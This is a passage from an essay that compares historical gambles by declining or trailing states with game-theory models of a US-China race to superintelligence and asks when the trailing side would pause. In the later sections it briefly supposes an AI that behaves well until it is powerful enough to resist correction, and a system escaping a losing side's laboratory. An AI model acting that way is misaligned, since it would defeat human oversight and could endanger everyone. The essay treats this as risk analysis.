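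Levy also doubts how far the experimental results apply to governments. Subjects in a laboratory know the odds and make one choice, whereas a state usually has to guess the odds, and its result depends on what other states do. Observers can often infer a leader's reference point only from the decision the theory is supposed to explain. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein may have risked war because he already thought of Kuwait as his. He may equally have risked it because his reference point was Iraq's position before the invasion, which he found intolerable. The theory also doesn't always predict that people facing losses will take risks. People often give small probabilities too much weight, which can make a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe look larger and the gamble less attractive.

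### The closing window

A third kind of state gambles because it expects to be weaker later. Dale Copeland, in a book in the series *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power once it has begun to decline. A rising state has little reason to attack, since it can get what it wants more easily by waiting. The danger grows when the decline looks both deep and inevitable. If there are several great powers, Copeland expects a declining state to attack only if it is much stronger than any other. If there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker one.

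Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains why a declining state may refuse a bargain, even though war is expensive for both sides. The two states would reach a settlement after the shift in power, but the declining state might find the terms worse than war now. The rising state cannot easily commit now to not using its strength later. In the example, suppose the gap is growing so fast that a state that concedes now will have only a 2 per cent chance of ever winning. The gamble is then worth taking if the value of catastrophe is above about −153, instead of −100.

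By this logic, a leader whose advantage is shrinking has more reason to act than a trailing power that is catching up. China's position is mixed. Its models have stayed within months of the American ones, but its deficit in computing power has grown. The Chinese government could be patient if it judged its position by its models, but it might think it was running out of time to act if it judged by its chips. The United States could feel the same pressure if it expected to lose its lead.

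The three explanations should leave different traces in the historical record.

| Explanation | Who should gamble | What the records should show | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling for resurrection | Rulers whom even a modest defeat would ruin | Private fear of overthrow or punishment | A safe way to lose |
| Prospect theory | Leaders who still measure from a position they have lost | Refusal to write off past losses | Time to accept the new position |
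| Closing window | States that expect to fall further behind | Forecasts of decline, and deadlines | A stable gap, or a deal that will hold |

### Germany's submarines, 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany was holding its lines, but its enemies had more people and resources, and a British blockade was restricting its food and fuel. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of documents on what followed, describes an army running out of ideas and a navy full of praise for the submarine. Under the rules of the time, a warship had to stop and search an unarmed merchant ship, and could sink it only after making sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell. To starve Britain, Germany would have to sink ships without warning, including neutral ones, and that was likely to bring the United States into the war.

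Germany's leaders understood this. On 8 January 1917 the military chiefs unanimously chose unrestricted submarine warfare, and they agreed to replace the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, if he would not cooperate. He gave way the next day. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the chief of the general staff, said, "We are counting on the possibility of war with America". A German parliamentary inquiry, whose 1920 report Gay reprints, concluded that everyone who took part expected war with the United States to follow.

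Germany also had the option of mediation. Its government had encouraged President Woodrow Wilson to mediate, and Wilson renewed his offer on 26 January, six days before the submarine campaign was due to begin. By then some submarines were already at sea, and the navy told the chancellor that it could not call them back. The inquiry doubted this, but thought that nobody in Berlin could have reversed the decision anyway. Mediation might well have failed, but because it was available, forgoing the campaign did not mean certain defeat.

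In the University of Rochester's *Why did the US enter World War I?*, Goemans reads the decision as a gamble for resurrection. He argues that the landowners and industrialists who dominated Germany feared a revolution unless they won the war and had spoils to hand out. He also finds something like a closing window, because the Germans expected to defeat Britain before an American army was ready, having seen how long British recruits took to prepare for the Battle of the Somme. They were right about the delay, since the Americans did not become a major force on the Western Front for another year.

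The navy's case for the campaign suggests a simpler cause, which is that leaders may underestimate the risk. In December 1916 the chief of the Admiralty Staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, promised a "guaranteed success" that would make Britain seek peace within five months, in the translation by German History in Documents and Images. He based the forecast on sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month, according to the version from the Naval History and Heritage Command. An official who believed him was not knowingly accepting long odds. In the worked example, if advisers persuade a government that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent rather than 15, the gamble looks worthwhile as long as the value of catastrophe is above −1,500. This moves the threshold more than prospect theory or the closing window did in their illustrations.

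Some officials had seen the weakness in the navy's case. The Spectator (1917) reported that Karl Helfferich, a minister who opposed the campaign, wrote a secret memorandum in February 1916, when the navy was promising victory in six months. He argued that the navy had not proved this, that the campaign would probably force America into the war, and that it might hurt Germany more than it hurt Britain.

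According to the historian Holger Herwig, the submarines reached Holtzendorff's target of 600,000 tons in March and sank 841,118 tons in April, the highest monthly total of either world war. But the United States declared war on 6 April, and Britain did not seek peace. It organised its merchant ships into protected convoys, and the losses fell.

Stibbe's *Germany's 'last card'* (2009) lists several other explanations for the decision, including the war aims of German industry and agriculture, revenge for the blockade, and a wish to raise morale during a hungry winter. Of the four cases considered here, this one best supports gambling for resurrection, because Goemans can point to a ruling class that expected to lose everything without victory. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory. Two days before the decision, Berlin was telling Washington that Germany could win the war. If German leaders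 believed that, they may not have thought they were choosing among losses.

### Japan, 1941

Japan's leaders were much less confident. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last roughly two years. Washington also wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937. That summer the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told Emperor Hirohito that he was not sure Japan could win a war with the United States. In August a government institute simulated such a war and concluded that Japan would lose.

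The idea of a closing window fits this case well. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme. Every month of delay also used up oil. Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient who might die on the operating table but would certainly decline without surgery. Copeland's theory does not fit perfectly, though, because he expects a declining state in a world of several great powers to attack only if it has a clear military advantage, and Japan was never the strongest power.

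Japan's reasoning in 1941 also shows signs of what prospect theory predicts. Tojo Hideki, the army minister and from October also the prime minister, argued that withdrawing from China would waste the lives Japan had already lost there. A decision based only on future consequences would have ignored those deaths. His government already thought of the empire as its own, so it saw withdrawal as a loss.

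Some leaders also feared for themselves. Army and navy officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior officials in 1936. Hirohito said after the war that there would have been a coup if he had vetoed the attack. He had an interest in saying so, but the murders make the fear believable. All three explanations have some support, and the records do not show how much each contributed. The closing-window explanation has the best evidence, because the forecasts and deadlines appear in the planning itself.

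Japan could have kept its home islands, its independence and probably some of its empire without going to war, by giving up most of its gains in China. Its leaders regarded that outcome as ruin and went to war instead, a risk that led to the destruction of their cities, foreign occupation and, for Tojo, execution.

### The Soviet bomb and the Moon

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in two major technological contests and behaved differently in each. In August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were working on a lighter and more powerful design, but Beria chose to copy the American one because it was known to work. The Soviet Union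 tested its copy in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

The theft reduced the technical risk of the bomb itself, but producing the plutonium was far more dangerous. At the Mayak plant in the Urals, workers received huge doses of radiation, and in 1949 they removed damaged fuel from the reactor by hand so that production could resume. From 1949 to 1956 the plant poured some 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water.

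The Soviet Union certainly cut corners at Mayak, but it is not clear that it did so because it was behind. Stalin's government had sacrificed its own people on a much larger scale when no rival was racing it. Most of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet test had succeeded. The United States also polluted while it was ahead. In December 1949 it deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine from its Hanford plant in Washington State, as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium production. Haste made the damage at Mayak worse, but some of it came from secrecy and indifference to the people nearby.

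The bomb project is also a poor example of gambling for resurrection, because Stalin was in little danger of losing office. He feared American power but thought he could catch up, so he did not face a closing window in Copeland's sense unless he expected an attack before the bomb was ready. The case mainly supports the narrower claim that a frightened trailing power may copy the leader where possible and may otherwise run great risks with its own citizens.

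The Soviet Union led the space race at first, launching the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in 1961. By 1967 the American Gemini flights had overtaken it, and no cosmonaut had flown for two years. That April it launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov on board, although all three earlier uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone badly. A solar panel failed to open, controllers ended the flight early, and Komarov died when his parachutes failed. Prospect theory could explain the haste as an effort to recover a lost lead. But three American astronauts had died in a fire during a test of Apollo 1 that January, so the pressure of the race was also dangerous for the side that was pulling ahead.

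The Soviet Union's later caution is stronger evidence against the idea that a losing state cannot stop itself. Soviet officials waited 18 months before they sent up another cosmonaut. In September 1968 an uncrewed craft, Zond 5, carried tortoises around the Moon and back. The Soviet Union might have beaten the Americans to the first crewed flight around the Moon if it had put cosmonauts on the next craft, Zond 6. It flew Zond 6 without a crew, and the craft lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing. The American crew of Apollo 8 flew around the Moon in December.

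The Soviet Union took a different kind of gamble with the N1, the rocket meant to carry a cosmonaut to the Moon. To save time and money, its builders never fired the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. In 1974 the government, which had already turned to space stations, gave up on the rocket. For years it publicly denied that it had ever been in a race to the Moon.

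The races for the atomic bomb and the Moon suggest that a trailing state's willingness to take risks depends more on the stakes than on the fact that it is losing. Stalin believed that without a bomb his country would be at the mercy of the United States, and he accepted terrible harm to get one. His successors wanted the prestige of a Moon landing, but they could live without it and could tell their citizens that they had never wanted it. A government that sought AI leadership for prestige could accept losing in a similar way, but one that expected superintelligence to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would be closer to Stalin's position.

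### Why famous gambles mislead

Four cases cannot show how often losing states gamble, and these four came to mind because they were dramatic. Most decisions to accept second place have few visible effects beyond a smaller budget, so they are easier to overlook than an attack like Pearl Harbor.

Copeland reports that German leaders started both world wars only after they saw their country declining, and that a declining great power brought on each of the seven major wars he counts before 1900. These cases suggest that major wars tend to begin with decline, but they do not show that decline usually leads to war. If 50 great powers declined and five of them started the only major wars, a historian who studied only those wars would find a declining aggressor every time, even though 90 per cent of the declining powers had not started one.

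Several states that were falling behind, or feared they were, did not attack their rivals. Around 1900 Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere instead of fighting while it still had the stronger navy. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was the weaker side in a contest between two powers, and its decline looked deep. Copeland thinks war is possible in that situation, but Mikhail Gorbachev bargained and withdrew. American fears of a missile gap in the late 1950s led to a weapons build-up but no attack. Several governments have also considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and decided against it.

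Dong Sun Lee reduces this bias by starting from shifts of power rather than wars, studying 14 shifts among great powers over two centuries, including a period of peace between Russia and Germany after 1870. Lee argues that the chance of war depends mainly on whether the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which promises a quick victory, or an attrition strategy, which means slowly wearing the enemy down. This would help explain Japan's decision to go to war, since its leaders had a plan for a fast opening campaign and hoped that the Americans would then negotiate. It also suggests that decline is most dangerous when the government has access to a plan that looks quick and decisive.

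People rarely call a gamble reckless when it works, which also distorts the record. Japan attacked a much larger Russia in 1904 and won. When the government institute predicted in 1941 that Japan would lose, Tojo reportedly replied that nobody had expected it to win in 1904 either.

### Gambles that can destroy the gambler

Germany under William II and Japan both took gambles that put their regimes at risk, and both regimes fell. So the danger of destroying one's own government is not always enough to stop a gamble. But powerful people in both countries believed that accepting the available terms would also destroy the order they depended on. Because they already feared that loss, the risk of a worse defeat deterred them less.

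Loss of control of AI is a different kind of danger because it could strike a state that was about to win, and could kill a ruler who would otherwise have survived second place in comfort. A president who expects defeat to mean retirement, and catastrophe to mean death along with everyone else, values these outcomes much as the country does. If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, both should concede. Gambling for resurrection applies fully only if the ruler expects a rival's victory to be about as deadly as a runaway AI. Even then, a ruler who cared about children or the nation's survival would distinguish between the two.

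The other two theories also weaken at this extreme. Levy notes that people facing losses may stop seeking risk when the losses are catastrophic. Experiments cannot settle this, because nobody in them risks a life or a government. In one that he describes, Chinese students could earn three times their normal monthly income in a session, and the larger payments changed their attitude to risk somewhat. Copeland assumes that states want security above all, so a declining state would accept a gamble that threatened its survival only if it thought decline threatened its survival as much. A state with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike has less reason to think decline is that dangerous.

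Wishful estimates could more easily recur in a race to superintelligence, because they can sway even a ruler who is terrified of catastrophe. Holtzendorff's colleagues could count the ships sunk each month, and the count was right, yet he was wrong about what Britain would do. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence that way, so advisers who want to continue would have more room to put it at 1 per cent, and a government that was behind would have a motive to believe them. Soviet space officials could see from crashed capsules that a flight was unsafe. An AI developer might get similar warnings from smaller failures, but not from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

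## What game-theory models say about the side that is behind

The worked example of a gamble used fixed odds and ignored the leader's response. In a real race, a trailing power's gain from cutting corners depends on whether the leader cuts them too. Formal models solve for both choices together by finding an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In some models the trailing side stops if the leader does, and in others it races however great the danger. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how much danger the trailing side would remove by holding back.

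### Skill and skipped safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that several later ones build on. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

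If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is one half, the chance falls to 60 per cent. The second team never wins in this version, but it determines how dangerous the race is, because the leader drops its precautions just far enough to make overtaking not worthwhile for the second team. At full enmity, a team that was 0.2 behind would have to abandon every precaution to draw level, and disaster would then be certain if it won.

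More information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose that two teams at full enmity each have a random capability between 0 and 4, so skill can matter four times as much as skipping all safety work. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, about 8 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 23 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a risk-taker wins only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if they are close together. At lower enmity, and when skill matters less, the race can be safer if both capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

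By this logic, the July 2026 headlines that put China level with the United States could have made the race more dangerous, and the hacking tests that showed a wide gap could have made it less so. But luck plays no part in the model, since the higher score always wins.

### What luck and secrecy change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but lets the weaker side win by luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where e is about 2.718, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is termed the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong's model.

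A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state drops improves its chances of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of states' capabilities makes the race safer. States relax when they learn they are far apart but cut corners when they learn they are close. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6.

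A trailing power that knows it is hopelessly behind has little reason to cut corners. A state that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, has more reason, because the race might be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, although it was not actually behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Most of the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, knew that they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to catch up.

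These cases show how the model works but do not test it. The paper chose them to fit its categories, and building many missiles is not the same as building them carelessly. The paper's example of a close and public race is better. The United States had not hurried its satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then attempted a launch in December, which failed, and reached orbit in January.

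In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. This makes the race riskier, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so leaves more of the safety work to the other. Advanced AI may well fit this version, since a system could escape from the losing side's laboratory.

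A trailing state that waits may learn enough to catch up safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which knowledge grows by chance and each side decides when to deploy. In the model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or very far behind, does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is not far behind cuts corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues compare the two sides to runners near the finish. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

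In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile rival is most tempted to gamble when it is slightly behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. In Armstrong's model, a close race is the most dangerous kind. If Stafford and colleagues are right, a leader that held a hostile rival slightly behind, for example by restricting its chips, could prolong the temptation to gamble.

### When the trailing side would pause

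Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask directly what would make each side stop. Each of two states either races or pauses, and five quantities determine which it prefers:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the trailing side.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control. Catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be larger than 1.
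- σ is uncertainty about the technology. It works as the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.
- *s* is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

Racing adds 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to a state's score. If both sides make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The strength of the boost from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the leader pauses, the trailing side also prefers to pause when

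*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2. Racing gives a boost of 0.15, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The ratio is the same for a state that is eight months behind and could save six months by skipping tests.

If both sides pause, the trailing side has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 per cent, but 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe, which adds a catastrophe risk of about 5.7 per cent. Its chance of a safe victory rises by about 20 percentage points, from 11.9 to 32.1 per cent. That gain is about 3.6 times the added risk, so the trailing side should race unless *C* is at least 3.6. In the earlier example, where victory was worth 100 and defeat 0, catastrophe would have to be worth −360 or less.

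If the trailing side pauses, the leader also pauses at any positive *C*, because the leader will probably win without hurrying. If the trailing side races, the leader still pauses when *C* is above about 1.35.

If the leader races, the threshold for the trailing side becomes *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1, or about 16.4. Pausing would cut the trailing side's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 3, but would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to 14.6, because the leader would probably still win with an unsafe system.

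Doubling σ to 0.2 makes luck matter more. The trailing side then has a better chance of winning without racing and gains less from racing, so a weaker fear of catastrophe is enough to make it hold back.

| Gap of 0.2, winner takes everything | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing side's chance of winning if both pause | 12% | 27% |
| Its chance if it races and the leader pauses | 38% | 44% |
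| Risk of catastrophe it adds by doing so | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| *C* at which it pauses if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| *C* at which it pauses if the leader races | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| *C* at which the leader pauses if the trailing side pauses | any positive | any positive |
| *C* at which the leader pauses if the trailing side races | 1.35 | 0.7 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds":

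- In Preemption, both sides race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing side races to overtake it.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma.
- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause.

With a gap of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the outcome is Preemption if *C* is below 1.35, Subversion if it is between 1.35 and 3.6, and Safe Harmony above that. Trust does not occur. With no gap, the outcome is Trust for every *C* from about 1.6 to 8.9. The trust dilemma in "The Manhattan Trap" may therefore fit two equal rivals better than a leader and a trailing rival. In the Subversion range, a leader that paused could not count on the trailing side to pause too.

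These results assume that both governments assign the same value to *C*. Suppose instead that the trailing government puts it at 10 and the leader puts it at 1. Mutual pausing is still stable, but so is mutual racing. A leader that sees little danger can therefore draw a frightened rival into a race, even though the rival would have paused if the leader had.

The threshold also rises with the gap, which seems to contradict the finding that distant laggards give up. At a gap of 0.5, the trailing side needs a *C* of about 4.1 before it will pause behind a pausing leader. Racing lifts its chance of winning only from 0.7 to 2.9 per cent, but it adds just 0.4 per cent to the risk of catastrophe and is free in this model. A real government would have to pay for chips and electricity, so it might well give up.

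Roussel and colleagues present their results as a case for a moratorium, but in their model one side eventually builds superintelligence even if both pause. In the main example, the trailing side then loses 88 per cent of the time. A moratorium that kept anyone from building it would be better for the trailing side. Suppose each state valued such a moratorium at 0.5, and a state that broke it would win for certain, with the usual 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Cheating would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above 2.3. The trailing side would need less fear of catastrophe to hold back than with a pause, and the leader would need more.

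It is unclear whether real governments are near these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that people see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This evidence shows worry about AI, but *C* compares how much worse catastrophe would be than defeat with how much better victory would be than defeat. A leader who is very worried about AI may still fear losing the race more.

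### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, greater fear of catastrophe does not restrain anyone. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces value *V*, of which the other state receives a share *S*. If the system is not safe, both states suffer ruin at a cost of *D* each. The expected payoffs are:

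- Going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Going second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. The harm from ruin, *D*, cancels out, so a state prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the winner keeps everything. Going first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and going second is worth −200. Both states would prefer that nobody deployed the system, which would be worth 0 to each, but each would rather go first than second. If *D* were 10,000, going first would be worth −1,930 and going second −2,000, so going first would still be better by 70. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region because it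 increases the expected loss from deployment without changing the advantage of going first.

The cancellation assumes that waiting does not lower the risk of ruin, because the rival would deploy an equally unsafe system instead. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive. The result can change if restraint has some chance of being mutual. If holding back in the example gave a 50 per cent chance that nobody would deploy, it would be worth −100, which is better than the −130 from deploying. Any chance above 35 per cent would make holding back the better choice.

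A second assumption, that both systems are equally safe, fits badly with a trailing power that cuts corners. When Tan relaxes it, the advantage of going first gains an extra term, *D* multiplied by the difference between the state's own chance of safety and its rival's. He applies this to a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival and hurries to save the world from it. But the term is negative for a state whose system is less likely to be safe. If the leader's system had a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the trailing side's had 80, going second would be worth −100 to the trailing side and going first −130. The trailing side should then let the leader win, and a larger *D* would strengthen its reason to do so.

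The suicide region is therefore a threat mainly when a trailing government believes that the leader will deploy regardless and that the leader's system is no safer than its own. Either government could easily believe both things about the other. The second belief is especially convenient because, without it, a government would have to admit that its own haste is the greater danger.

Tan also expects inspections to help less as the race nears its end. While neither side is close to deployment, a state that can confirm its rival is not ready has time for safety work. But once the trailing side can see that the leader is almost ready, it may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything.

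### Sharing the prize

A smaller reward for winning might stop the race even if fear of catastrophe cannot. In Tan's formula, the advantage of going first disappears when *S* is one half, because both states then get the same benefit and only the first one pays for the project. A share somewhat below half is enough to prevent deployment that would leave the two states worse off in total. The required share is (1 − π)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*], which in the example is 40 per cent if *D* is 100 and 49 per cent if *D* is 1,000. The worse the possible catastrophe, the closer to equal the division has to be.

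Tan also considers a penalty that only the state deploying an unsafe system would pay. The penalty would have to be twice *D* to restrain that state fully, and Tan concedes that no state could put up that much money when the risk is global ruin.

Prize-sharing lowers *W* in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 in their main example, the trailing side pauses behind a leader that has paused once *C* reaches about 2.2, instead of 3.6. If *W* is below about 0.22, it pauses at any positive *C*. A modest share can therefore be useful in their model, because fear of catastrophe also gives the trailing side a reason to pause. Fear gives it no such reason in Tan's baseline model, so the share has to provide the whole incentive.

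Both calculations assume that the winner will compensate the loser as promised. A trailing power would have to trust its rival to do this after winning, when the rival might have a decisive strategic advantage and nobody could enforce the promise. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that avoids some of this difficulty. The trailing side agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Because the leader could share them during the race, it could stop sharing if the trailing side cheated, and the trailing side could resume its own work if the leader stopped.

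### Rivals that start level

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have produced two further models with different conclusions. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives two equal states a choice between normal and accelerated development. The first state to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both incur a shared loss *c*. A state that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first.

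Accelerating against a rival that holds back is worthwhile if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter, the left side is 20, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 20 and in a trust dilemma when it is above 20.

Unlike in Tan's model, a large enough catastrophe makes restraint stable here. But if the rival has already accelerated, a state loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because Abraham and colleagues model states that can still decide whether to have a race and he models states already in one.

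Neither state starts behind in the RAND model, but we can apply it to a trailing state by using the chances of winning from Roussel and colleagues' main example. Accelerating alone would raise the trailing side's chance by 26 percentage points, from 12 to 38 per cent, but the leader's by only nine, from 88 to 97. With *A* and *B* as before, a shared cost of about 7 would be enough to restrain the leader, but restraining the trailing side would take about 21.

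Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose again each period until one of them reaches AGI. Each state can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It works poorly against a trailing power that expects its rival to reach AGI next year, because that power has little future cooperation to lose.

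Root (2026), the other RAND author, is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the Chinese and US economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for them to sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

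Repeated play makes things worse in Root's model, though it can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Sabotage matters especially to the side that is behind. In a model that offers only racing and pausing, a trailing state can improve its position only by moving faster. If it can also damage the leader's project, it does not need to build a dangerous system of its own to avoid defeat, although it may start a war instead.

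### A follower that can hurry safely

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which the trailing side can race without being reckless. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, that is slower than the top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

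In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on the rate at which disaster would strike if both companies raced, which they summarise in a single number. If that number is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint between level companies is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, but a strategy they call pacing is. Between the two limits, both racing and pacing are possible. When *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A greater danger of disaster favours restraint in this model, the reverse of Tan's result, because a company can reduce the risk by slowing the most advanced system.

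Under the pacing strategy, the company that is behind always develops at top speed until it catches up. The leader may slow down and wait, provided it has not gone too far beyond what is safe. Once they are level, the two advance together, only as fast as safety knowledge grows. The follower adds no danger while it is catching up, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system.

Between the two limits, the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same once they are level. In one example where the follower never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. Above the upper limit, the leader can gain by slowing down briefly even if the follower always races, because avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

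This model is the most encouraging for a trailing power, and its assumptions about defeat are the mildest. Nobody wins outright, the company in second place keeps earning money, and in a disaster the companies lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to China and the United States. That would require each government to see second place as a smaller share of the benefits rather than as subjection, and both to have the same safety knowledge. A trailing state that copied the leader's capabilities without its safety methods could cause a disaster at a level of AI that the leader had already handled safely.

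Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range of danger. If a company can hide its progress for six months and *g* is one half, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies can change speed at any time and respond when they see a rival cheating. It does harm in Armstrong's model, where teams choose only once and can use information only to judge how close the race is.

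### Why the models disagree

The models differ more on what a desperate state would achieve by holding back than on how it reasons. The percentages below come from the worked examples.

| Situation | Shared danger if the trailing side races | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues, leader pauses | 5.7% | none |
| Roussel and colleagues, leader races | 15% | 14.6% |
| Abraham and colleagues, rival holds back | *c* | none |
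| Abraham and colleagues, rival accelerates | *c* | *c* |
| Tan, rival deploys an equally unsafe system | 20% | 20% |
| Fudenberg and Koh, follower still behind | set by the leader | set by the leader |

If the leader holds back, the trailing side can remove a real danger by doing the same, so the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe will deter it from racing. But if the leader races on, the trailing side would give up its chance of winning for little or no extra safety by holding back. This is true whether Beijing or Washington is behind. Tan's pessimism would be justified for a government that was sure its rival would never stop, but the leader can weaken that belief by visibly slowing down. In Roussel and colleagues' main example, the trailing side's threshold for restraint falls from 16.4 to 3.6 when the leader pauses.

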